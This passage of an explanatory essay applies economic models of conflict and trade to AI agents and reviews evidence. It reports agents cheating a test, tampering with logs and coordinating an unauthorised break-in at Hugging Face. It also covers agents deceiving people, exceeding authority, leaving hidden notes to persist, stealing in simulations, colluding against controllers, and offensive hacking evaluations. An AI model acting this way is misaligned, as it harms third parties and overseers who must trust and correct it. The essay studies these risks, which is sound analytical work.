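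Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and "let humans starve in the dark", though a more capable AI might overcome the shortage by developing fusion power. They are more hopeful about an AI short of specialised computer chips, which people do not need to survive. It could use its chips for its most valuable work and pay humans in other goods. But it would want to build more chips, and chip factories need land and energy.

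Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. In the example, the AI would give up to 10 designs for a repair. If it learned to do 100 repairs an hour, it would give at most 1, and a human could earn no more than 2 designs an hour. If it instead became ten times faster at making designs and no faster at repairs, it would give up to 100. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the value of human work, depending on which tasks the AI gets better at.

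### Trade among AIs

AIs might respect human property even if humans had nothing left to sell. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs which trade with one another would need secure property themselves. If they took everything humans owned, each AI would have reason to fear it might be next, and would work and invest less. The essay compares this with Alaska, whose wealth it puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take that wealth, but doing so would destroy confidence in property everywhere.

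Suppose an AI owns 100 units and would gain 10 from seizing human property. It should refrain if it thinks the seizure carries more than about a 9 percent chance of losing everything it owns. If it would gain only 1 unit, a chance of about 1 percent is enough to deter it. Humans who own a small part of the economy might be safer because robbing them would bring each AI so little.

This argument depends on there being many AIs that fear one another, whereas Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. The essay acknowledges that a single dominant AI would have no such fear. It estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software alone, but this is a personal judgement based on very noisy data. AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rights either. According to the essay, they probably could not, because they might still hide information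 and be unable to bind themselves to agreements.

AIs might also agree to protect only one another's property. Since it is usually easy to tell humans from AIs, robbing humans need not make AIs fear for their own property. For example, the United States took much of Native Americans' land while continuing to protect settlers' property. But the essay argues that breaking treaties with the Cherokees and others hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust its offers and by worsening later wars. It concludes that human property would be safest if many kinds of AI developed gradually and worked in organisations alongside people.

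Trade among AIs could weaken the protection that humans get from trading with AIs. In Martin and colleagues' study of war, countries that traded more with the rest of the world had less to lose from a dispute with any one partner. Similarly, an AI that can buy repairs from other AIs loses little if it stops buying them from humans.

### What the models of arming add

Salib and Goldstein do not analyse how much each side would arm. In their tables, the two sides either attack or live in peace, and peace uses no resources. In the earlier bargaining model, two sides that expected to settle still put a third of their resources into arms when war would destroy half the goods. AIs and humans would have similar reasons to arm. Salib and Goldstein recommend that humans develop an off switch, even an unreliable one, and a means of destroying chip production in an emergency, both of which count as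 arming. If staying armed used up 1 unit per trade for each side, each trade would bring a side only 2, and it would take 2,501 trades to earn more than 5,000.

Legal rights would not remove this need. Human courts could enforce contracts against an AI only as long as humans could punish it, and could protect the AI only as long as other humans obeyed the courts. The law could still help each side predict what the other will do, much as the constitution in Bös and Kolmar's model does without an outside enforcer. Such predictions matter when peace and mutual attack are both equilibria.

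A longer future can favour attack over trade if the attacker keeps what it captures. Salib and Goldstein fix the payoff from a successful attack at 5,000, but an attacker that captured computers or power stations could use them for years. Suppose trade brings an AI 3 units per period, while an attack costs 1,000 units and the captured resources then bring 4 per period. At δ = 0.998, trade is worth 1,500 and attack 1,000. At δ = 0.9995, trade is worth 6,000 and attack 7,000. Patience also favours fighting in McBride and Skaperdas's model when victory is permanent. If trade brought 5 units per period, it would be better than attack at any δ.

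Repeated trade is most likely to keep the peace if it brings more in each period than the captured resources would, and if neither side expects to become much weaker. An AI might also neither trade nor attack. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of exchange, a side does neither if it can produce nearly as much alone, and an AI with its own power supply and robots might do the same.

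## How AI agents would change the parameters of the models

An AI's choice between trading, seizing and withdrawing depends on the same parameters as a farmer's or a state's, but AI agents could change the values of those parameters. Some of the likely changes make property safer, others make it easier to take, and several could have either effect.

| Parameter | Likely direction with AI agents | What the models then predict |
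|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals, n | Up if copies have separate goals, down if they act as one | More rivals arm more and consume less |
| Fixed cost of an attack | Down | Deterring thieves costs more |
| Offence effectiveness, θ | Probably up for now, unknown later | Owners spend more on defence, then give up on full security |
| Decisiveness, m | Unknown | If it rises, both sides arm more and the weaker loses ground |
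| Surviving share, s | Up for computing power and accounts | More arming and more reason to fight |
| Discount factor, δ | Unknown | Patience favours peace if losers can retaliate, war if victory is permanent |
| Shifts in power, Δ | Larger and faster | The declining side has more reason to attack first |
| Value of going it alone, γ | Unknown | If it rises, trade stops sooner |
| Ability to commit | Up between AIs, less so with humans | Peace without arms becomes possible, but so does extortion |

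### Copies and cheap attacks

Anyone with the software and spare hardware can copy an AI agent. Copies that share a goal and pool their resources count as one side in the models, while copies that each want resources for themselves count as separate rivals.

Separate copies do more harm than the newcomers in the production model, because each newcomer brought 100 units of resources, while a copy adds none and has to run on existing hardware. At m = 1, two sides with 200 units between them consume 100 in total. If copying turns them into ten rivals with 20 units each, total consumption falls to 20.

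Copies of an AI agent may also need very little to survive. In the earlier fight over 200 units of land, with m = 0.5, four contestants could each get the 25 goods they needed. If a copy needs only 2 goods, copies can keep entering until there are about 50 contestants, but a human who needs 25 would get too little to survive once there were five.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from mutants that multiply faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero, even though there is no fighting.

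The number of rivals could also fall. Hadfield and Koh point out that human firms are limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and dislike work, and AI agents need not have either problem. If the ten rivals merged into two blocs, total consumption would return to 100. But good coordination also helps attackers, as it did in De Dreu and colleagues' experiment.

If a unit of resources buys more arms for everyone, the ratio form predicts no change in spending, because only the ratio of arms matters. Under the logistic form, spending can rise. In the contest for 200, neither side armed at k = 0.01. If a unit of resources bought three times as many arms, k would in effect be 0.03, and the unarmed peace would end.

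A fall in the fixed cost of attacking matters under either form. In the earlier example, the thief had to spend 9 before attacking the owner. At θ = 1, the owner could deter him with 49 units of defence and keep 51. If software cut the fixed cost to 1, deterrence would take 81 units and leave the owner with only 19. The owner would do better to build 25 units, lose half the goods and end up with 25.

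Criminals already use software of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes programs that began as legitimate security-testing tools and now carry out automated attacks at low cost. One security firm found them on 8,105 computers, though this is not the number of attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observes that the programs mostly exploit leaked passwords, default settings and similar lapses. A modest defence should therefore still stop many of these attacks.

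### Attack and defence in computer security

In the example of the owner and the thief, full deterrence was worthwhile only while offence effectiveness, θ, was at most 0.5. A moderate rise in θ would therefore first increase spending on security, and only later lead to theft.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long human experts need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends, although AISI had only six tasks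 of eight hours or more to measure them with.

AISI then built a harder test, which *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems in a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

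Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no person or AI was watching the network to respond, and an important Windows protection was off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and larger budgets or human help might improve them.

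*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, is more reassuring about the first of the two Astra models. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but not in fully hardened targets. It scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent on evading detection, barely above Sol's 51. AISI's test had no security team to evade, so it did not measure this skill. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* likewise says the results do not show that a model could get past a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

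All these tests measure only attack, as does OpenAI's threshold for "critical" cyber capability, which concerns what a model can do to hardened systems. But θ also depends on what defenders can do with the same technology. If AI makes a unit of attack ten times as effective and a unit of defence five times as effective, θ doubles, whereas it doesn't change if both become ten times as effective.

Defenders currently have a handicap. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that they cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that the obstacle is mostly organisational. A company that lets an AI change its live systems risks disrupting its own business, whereas an attacker has little to lose from disrupting someone else's. The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as advising human staff.

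The record of actual attacks is less clear than the test results. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. By December, AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. So far, AI has probably done more to make known kinds of attack cheaper than to defeat good defences.

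In the longer run, θ could fall. A software maker that finds a flaw before release can remove it from every copy, and AI is getting better at finding flaws. But old systems that nobody can patch will remain, and an attacker needs only one way in. Decoys may also lower θ. The NCSC suggests planting false credentials where no legitimate user would go, which wastes an attacking agent's time and alerts the defender. Because attackers can't tell which systems have decoys, these could also protect systems without them, as hidden burglar alarms can protect neighbouring houses.

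### Whether a small lead takes everything

We can't estimate m from AISI's test, although the jump from no successes to only successes looks like high decisiveness. The AI models faced a fixed network, not a rival that was also arming, and nobody knows how much stronger the newer models were in the relevant sense.

Computing power resembles land more than grain, because whoever captures it can use it in the next fight. In the fight over land, two sides could coexist only if m was below 1. AI might lower that limit. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which a firm's agents generate data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm copies the improvement to all of them. Suppose that, as a result, a 1 percent lead in resources brings a 1.5 percent lead in arms. Successive gains then shrink only if 1.5m is below 1, so coexistence requires m below 0.67. Hwang's estimate for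 seventeenth-century battles, 0.70, would then be too high for coexistence.

Imitation can shorten a leader's advantage. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A leader whose rivals can soon obtain similar software may not stay ahead long enough for its gains to compound, unless it has meanwhile captured hardware that they cannot copy.

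### What survives a seizure

An army that takes a city usually damages it, but a thief with the right password can take over an account or a data centre while it keeps running. The surviving share s could then be close to 1.

The two-period model shows why this matters and why s alone is not enough to predict war. Suppose 90 percent of the prize survives a fight, R = 100 and δ = 1. Both sides have already bought their arms for the first period.

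| | m = 1 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| War pays if s is above | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Second-period arms that fighting saves each side | 45 | 9 |
| Average loss to destruction for each side | 20 | 20 |
| Average payoff from settling | 155 | 191 |
| Average payoff from fighting | 180 | 180 |

At m = 1 the model predicts war, because winning ends the need for arms, and this saves more than the fighting destroys. At m = 0.2 the two sides would hardly arm against each other anyway, so winning would save them little and they settle. Being able to seize resources intact is therefore most dangerous when contests are also decisive.

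Owners can make their property less useful to a thief. If stolen chips shut down without a code from the owner, the thief can use a smaller fraction χ of the loot. In the earlier example, the owner netted 33 at θ = 0.75. If χ fell from 1 to 0.5, the owner could deter the thief with 37.5 units and keep 62.5. However, a capable AI might defeat such a lock, and an intruder who got the code could use the lock against the owner.

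Attacks on computers can also do lasting damage. After an AI-powered hack, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. A war between states over data centres would destroy far more than stealing a password does. A high s is plausible for a quiet takeover, but not for everything an AI might want to seize.

Stolen software fits the conflict model badly, because a thief who copies an AI model ends the owner's exclusive use of it but leaves the owner with the original.

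### Patience

An AI agent does not age, but its owner may soon replace it. If it has a 50 percent chance of being replaced before the next period, its δ should be at most 0.5, unless it cares about what happens after it is replaced. By the earlier calculations, two sides with a δ of 0.5 would break an agreement to stay unarmed, which required a δ of at least 0.66. They would still fight for a permanent victory at s = 0.9 and m = 1, which required only 0.29.

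An agent whose successors share its goal could be much more patient. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. This suggests some concern for the future, but one act in a test is not enough to estimate a discount factor.

Whether patience favours peace depends on whether the loser of a fight can retaliate, so even a reliable measurement of an AI's discount factor δ would not settle the question. If copies and backups make an AI hard to eliminate, a rival has less hope of defeating it permanently. Humans have no backups, so an AI that is cautious about fighting other AIs could, with the same δ, be dangerous to people.

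### Larger and faster shifts in power

The same lead in months matters more when progress is faster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend. If one of two equal rivals gains a 7-month lead and strength doubles every 8 months, the leader becomes 1.8 times as strong, and at m = 1 the other side's chance of winning falls from 50 to 35 percent. If strength doubles every 4.7 months, that chance falls to 26 percent. In the model of preventive war with δ = 0.9 and c = 1, an expected fall of 6.7 percentage points is enough to make an equal rival attack.

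These numbers measure the length of hacking tasks, and treating that length as a measure of strength is a large assumption. The model also assumes that both sides foresee the shift and that it lasts. AISI did not foresee the Zero Energy result, and a rival cannot attack in advance of a shift it does not expect. Some gains are also hard to see from outside. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a test that the earlier one had failed, without any new release. If rivals catch up within months, the trailing side can wait, while the leader may be tempted to use its advantage before it fades.

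AI agents could renegotiate much more often than governments do, but this would do little to prevent attacks. If the sides bargain twice as often, power shifts half as far between bargains, but the rising side has half as much to hand over each time. In the original example, where the declining side would win 60 percent of fights, the shift needed to provoke an attack falls from 5.6 points per period to 2.7 per half-period. Keeping the peace would require power to shift more slowly overall.

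### Going it alone

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, a side gives up armed exchange if the value of its own production, γ, is above 1/(m + 1). AI could raise γ. Hadfield and Koh expect that agents may apply what they learn in one field to others, so a firm that uses them could produce more of what it now buys.

γ is the ratio of what a unit of resources yields when people work alone to what it yields in joint production. AI agents may raise both yields, and they can search for partners and check prices with little effort. If a unit yields 0.45 goods alone and 1 in joint production, γ is 0.45 and exchange is worthwhile up to a decisiveness of about 1.2. If agents raise only the joint yield, to 1.2, γ falls to 0.375 and exchange remains worthwhile up to about 1.7.

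A high γ leads to peaceful withdrawal only if home production is safe from seizure. Otherwise, a self-sufficient AI has less trade to lose by attacking.

### Promises in code

Under anarchy, the rivals in the contest for 200 could not trust each other to stay unarmed. They might be able to if they were programs that could read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced games between such programs in 2004. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

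If both rivals submit a program that stays unarmed when the other program is identical and otherwise arms with 50 units, each nets 100. If one rival submits a different program, it faces 50 units of arms and can net at most 50. Peace without arms is therefore an equilibrium, even if the rivals meet only once and no court can enforce an agreement.

Requiring identical code is fragile, since a single extra space would start an arms race. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a sturdier program, DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, each needs a proof about the other. A proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so its existence would make the statement true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal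 system that can prove this link can also prove the statement. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues proved a version for searches of limited length, which shows that the two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. DupocBot also never cooperates with a program that would not cooperate in return, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

Inspectable code makes threats as well as promises credible. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that conditional commitments between two players can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the contest for 200, a program could demand 190 and commit to arming with 200 units if it met any program that refused. The other side's best reply to 200 units is not to arm, which leaves it with nothing, so it would do better to accept 10. Both programs can be part of an equilibrium, so the theorem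 shows that peace is possible but does not guarantee fair terms.

The programs must also be able to interpret each other's code. A large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can yet prove much about what one will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces formal proofs with language models that read and interpret the opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability on 239 short programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best model correctly predicted 88 percent of the time whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. When language models wrote the programs, the models instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents.

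If each program in the contest for 200 judges the other correctly 88 percent of the time, two honest programs net about 94 each on average, while a program that always arms nets at most 62. But the test programs came from a public library, and their writers had not designed them to fool an AI reader. A cheat that could escape detection more than about 39 percent of the time would net more than an honest program.

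A side must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run, because the AI's owner may be able to replace the program after the inspection. It must also know that the other side has no arms outside the program's control. In many real cases, one agent can question another but cannot see inside it. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about its opponent. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible, and cooperative programs spread further in a simulated population.

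They regard this as a danger, because the agents may cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. Humans cannot show an AI their source code. Constitutions and company bylaws are a rough substitute, but people can break or reinterpret them. Better commitment among AIs could therefore secure their property against one another while leaving humans to face a single, well-coordinated bloc.

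### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

The models treat each side as one decision-maker. This may suit a thousand copies of an AI agent with one goal better than it suits a country, but copies with different instructions or memories can have different goals. The sides also may not be "AIs" and "humans". A company and its agents might compete against a rival company and its agents.

Each side in the conflict models also has a fixed goal that it knows. Hadfield and Koh are reluctant to assume this about AI agents. In some experiments, language models choose much as textbook economic agents do, but other experiments cast doubt on whether their preferences are stable. Training can also have odd side effects. After researchers trained one language model to write insecure code, it suggested that a user with marriage problems hire an assassin.

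An AI agent might change its own preferences to gain a bargaining advantage, or its owner might change them first. Suppose two agents bargain over 100 goods, of which half would survive a fight, so each expects 25 from fighting. If one owner builds an agent that would rather fight than take less than 70, the other side should accept 30. If both owners do this, the agents fight and each expects 25 instead of an equal share of 50.

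Average winnings may be the wrong measure of what an AI wants. In the models, each side values the resources it does not spend on arms, but an agent with a single task may have no use for them. If it needed the whole prize to finish the task and had 100 units of resources, it would spend all 100 on arms, instead of the usual 50, to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent against a rival that spends 50. An agent that needed only a guaranteed tenth of the prize might readily accept a settlement that gave it that share. Limited goals can thus lead to more conflict or less, depending on whether the agent can reach them without fighting.

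The economic models' assumption of anarchy fits today's AI agents worst, because the agents have owners who are subject to the law and can usually switch them off. In AISI's tests, people told the AI what to attack, so the results measure how effective AI would be as a weapon, not whether it would choose to take anything. For now, many of the parameters describe contests between people who use AI. The economic models would describe the agents themselves only to the extent that the agents chose their own goals, controlled their own resources and could escape punishment.

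## AI agents observed when they can produce, trade or seize

Researchers can give AI agents resources, useful work and a chance to steal, and watch what they do. If the economic models apply, agents should steal more when theft requires little effort or when a victim cannot retaliate. But an agent built on a language model has learned from human writing, and may instead act on whatever associations its instructions trigger.

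Earlier experiments used simpler agents that learned from rewards by trial and error. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents could grow fruit, eat it or exchange it. At first they mostly grew the fruit they wanted to eat, so they had little to trade. Trade appeared when the experimenters penalised hunger or restricted what each agent could grow. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that regularly gathered around a campfire developed trade and something like tolerated theft. Both weakened when the agents had less reason to gather.

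In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a similar choice to agents built on language models. Each day, an agent could farm, trade or fight others for their resources, and its main motive was survival. Later studies compared several models in the same situation, which helps to separate the effect of the situation from the tendencies of one model.

### Two agents and no food

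Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. An agent lost 1 unit per turn by staying still and died when it ran out. It could give energy to the other agent, or kill it and take its energy. The instructions mentioned no penalty for attacking, so an agent trying to live as long as possible should have attacked at once, which would have let it live about 40 turns instead of 20.

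GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. However, the instructions did not tell the agents to survive, so the theory predicts an attack only if survival was already one of their goals.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the added sentence didn't change what an agent could gain or lose by attacking, so an agent weighing those gains and losses had no reason to change its behaviour. GPT-4o may have been acting out the kind of scene that the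 wording suggested.

Judging by the percentages, each condition had only six trials, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. In preliminary tests, changing the wording from "attack and kill" to "attack" made little difference.

Scarcity may have mattered too. In a longer simulation where agents could gather energy, GPT-4o often shared it and attacked only occasionally. This fits the theory, since a starving agent has no productive alternative to theft. But the longer simulation also had many more agents and let them reproduce, which could also explain the difference.

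### Five artificial towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulations for much longer, with five towns of ten agents each running for 15 days. Agents needed energy to survive. They could earn credits by producing useful work, give credits to one another, or steal up to 10 at a time from a nearby agent. The rules prohibited theft, and victims would know who stole from them. Agents could also vote on new rules and punishments.

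Four models each ran one town alone, and all four shared the fifth. The table shows violence, theft and arson as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Survivors out of ten in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

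The Grok agents all died within four days, after committing about 180 crimes (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). The GPT-5-mini agents seldom broke the rules but also died. They cast no votes, so they cannot have been voted out and must have run out of energy. Peaceful agents can therefore still fail to produce enough to survive.

The cost of theft was the same in every town, so it cannot explain these differences. Akkil and colleagues did not test whether a higher cost would have reduced theft. The behaviour of other agents seemed to matter, since Grok's violation rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town. One Claude agent there stole twice from a Gemini agent that had repeatedly burned down its home and the library. The Claude agent had broken no rules in the all-Claude town. Its thefts look like retaliation, which can protect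 property in the models of repeated dealings.

Much of the violence was not appropriation. Only 24 of the 237 violations in the mixed town were thefts, while 55 were arson, which gained the arsonist no credits. The instructions told agents to use arson only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording may have encouraged some of the arson by suggesting that agents could play such a character.

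Agents could also get credits dishonestly without breaking these rules on theft and violence. In the all-Claude town, which had no theft, agents told others that they had no credits left and asked for one, when records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, although agents often sent the same lie to several others.

The details come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say other runs had broadly similar outcomes, but they do not claim to rank the models. They chose smaller and cheaper models for most of the towns, so a company's best model might behave differently.

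### The length of the game and the wording of the prompt

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied the rules. In each round, agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and staying peaceful while a rival attacked. Each model played 20 games under each set of rules, for a total of 320. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

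| Model | Two agents, unknown length | Three agents, unknown length | Two agents, known to last ten rounds | Two agents, unknown length, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

All four models attacked more often when there were three agents or when they knew the game would last ten rounds. Messages reduced attacks by every model except Sonnet, which did not attack even without them. The messages were not binding, but such messages can help when peace is worthwhile only if the other side also expects it.

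The effect of knowing which round is last is harder to interpret. Agents often argued that since both sides would attack in the last round, they had no reason to keep the peace in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument, called *backward induction*, is standard in textbooks on repeated games. It works here if the final round's outcome is the only one that counts.

But suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and payoffs add up across rounds. In round 9, an agent that expects mutual attack in round 10 gets 3 + 2 = 5 by waiting and only 4 by attacking a peaceful rival, so peace until the last round is an equilibrium. The instructions did not specify how payoffs added up, yet 60 of the 80 games with a known ending ended with an attack in round 1. The agents may have analysed the game, or they may have repeated a familiar argument that did not necessarily apply.

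Chupilkin's game also leaves out production and plunder. Attackers won nothing they could use in later rounds, so the results cannot test McBride and Skaperdas's prediction that a longer future encourages fighting for a lasting victory.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests more directly whether wording affects decisions. Two fictional countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The experimenters fixed the first nine rounds and asked nine language models to choose the nuclear-armed country's final move, changing only the language of the prompt. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which reviews this research, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. The review adds that in another crisis simulation, a model's decisions could change when the simulation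 was rerun, so researchers need many runs to distinguish an effect of language from chance.

Decisiveness has received even less attention. A search reported in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published comparisons of people and language models in ratio-form contests or all-pay auctions. The nearest evidence comes from the Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. People beat language models in a tournament described in *Not Yet* (2026), so the models do not necessarily choose well in contests even when their goal is clear.

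*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reports that competing agents in simulated markets have colluded and divided markets between them without instructions to do so. It cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which only strict enforcement curbed the collusion. This suggests that agents respond to penalties, although colluding agents take money from customers through prices rather than by fighting over property.

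### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents took access to real computers by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

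About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results, partly by trying to tamper with logs. *Brief independent investigation* quotes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

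According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Greenblatt focuses on the agents' attempts to trick the scoring system, but both accounts describe agents cheating on a test. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

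The break-in fits part of the definition of appropriation, because the agents used computing time to gain access that belonged to someone else. But the access was only a means to a test score, which no rival held and the agents could not buy. They could get the score only by solving the problems or by cheating, so the break-in resembles faking one's own output more than stealing someone else's.

Suppose an agent cares only about its score and can solve 30 percent of the problems honestly or fake solutions to 90 percent. If the testers catch half of the fakes and give them no marks, the agent still scores 45 percent by cheating. Honest work would score higher only if they caught more than two thirds of the fakes.

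The incident also shows that many copies of an AI can coordinate an attack without being told to. In De Dreu and colleagues' experiment, attacks by groups of three people often failed because the group could not coordinate. The agents at OpenAI could communicate and pursued similar scores, so they may have lost nothing by helping one another. Copies might cooperate less if they had to divide stolen goods.

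Agents in other incidents were also trying to complete a task. The Decoder reports that Anthropic described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report*, written before the break-in, found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the tasks or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

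### Agents with something to keep

The theory of repeated conflict concerns actors who keep what they win and expect to use it later. Masumori and Ikegami's agents could remember only their last three turns. Agents in Emergence World kept their credits for at most 15 days, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. These cases can't show how an agent would behave if it owned a business, pursued the same goal for years and feared that a rival might replace it.

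Researchers who watched AI agents only under close supervision also could not tell an honest agent from one that held back because humans were likely to catch it. As in the earlier example, an AI with a valuable business might steal if humans were unlikely to catch it, while an honest agent would hold back even then.

A better experiment would let agents keep their earnings from one task to the next and give them a real chance to buy what they need. Researchers could then vary the cost of theft, how decisive fights are and how long the agents expect to deal with each other, while keeping the wording the same. They would also need to repeat each case with different wording. If agents stole less when theft cost more, and changing the wording had no effect, the economic models would be a reasonable guide to their behavior.
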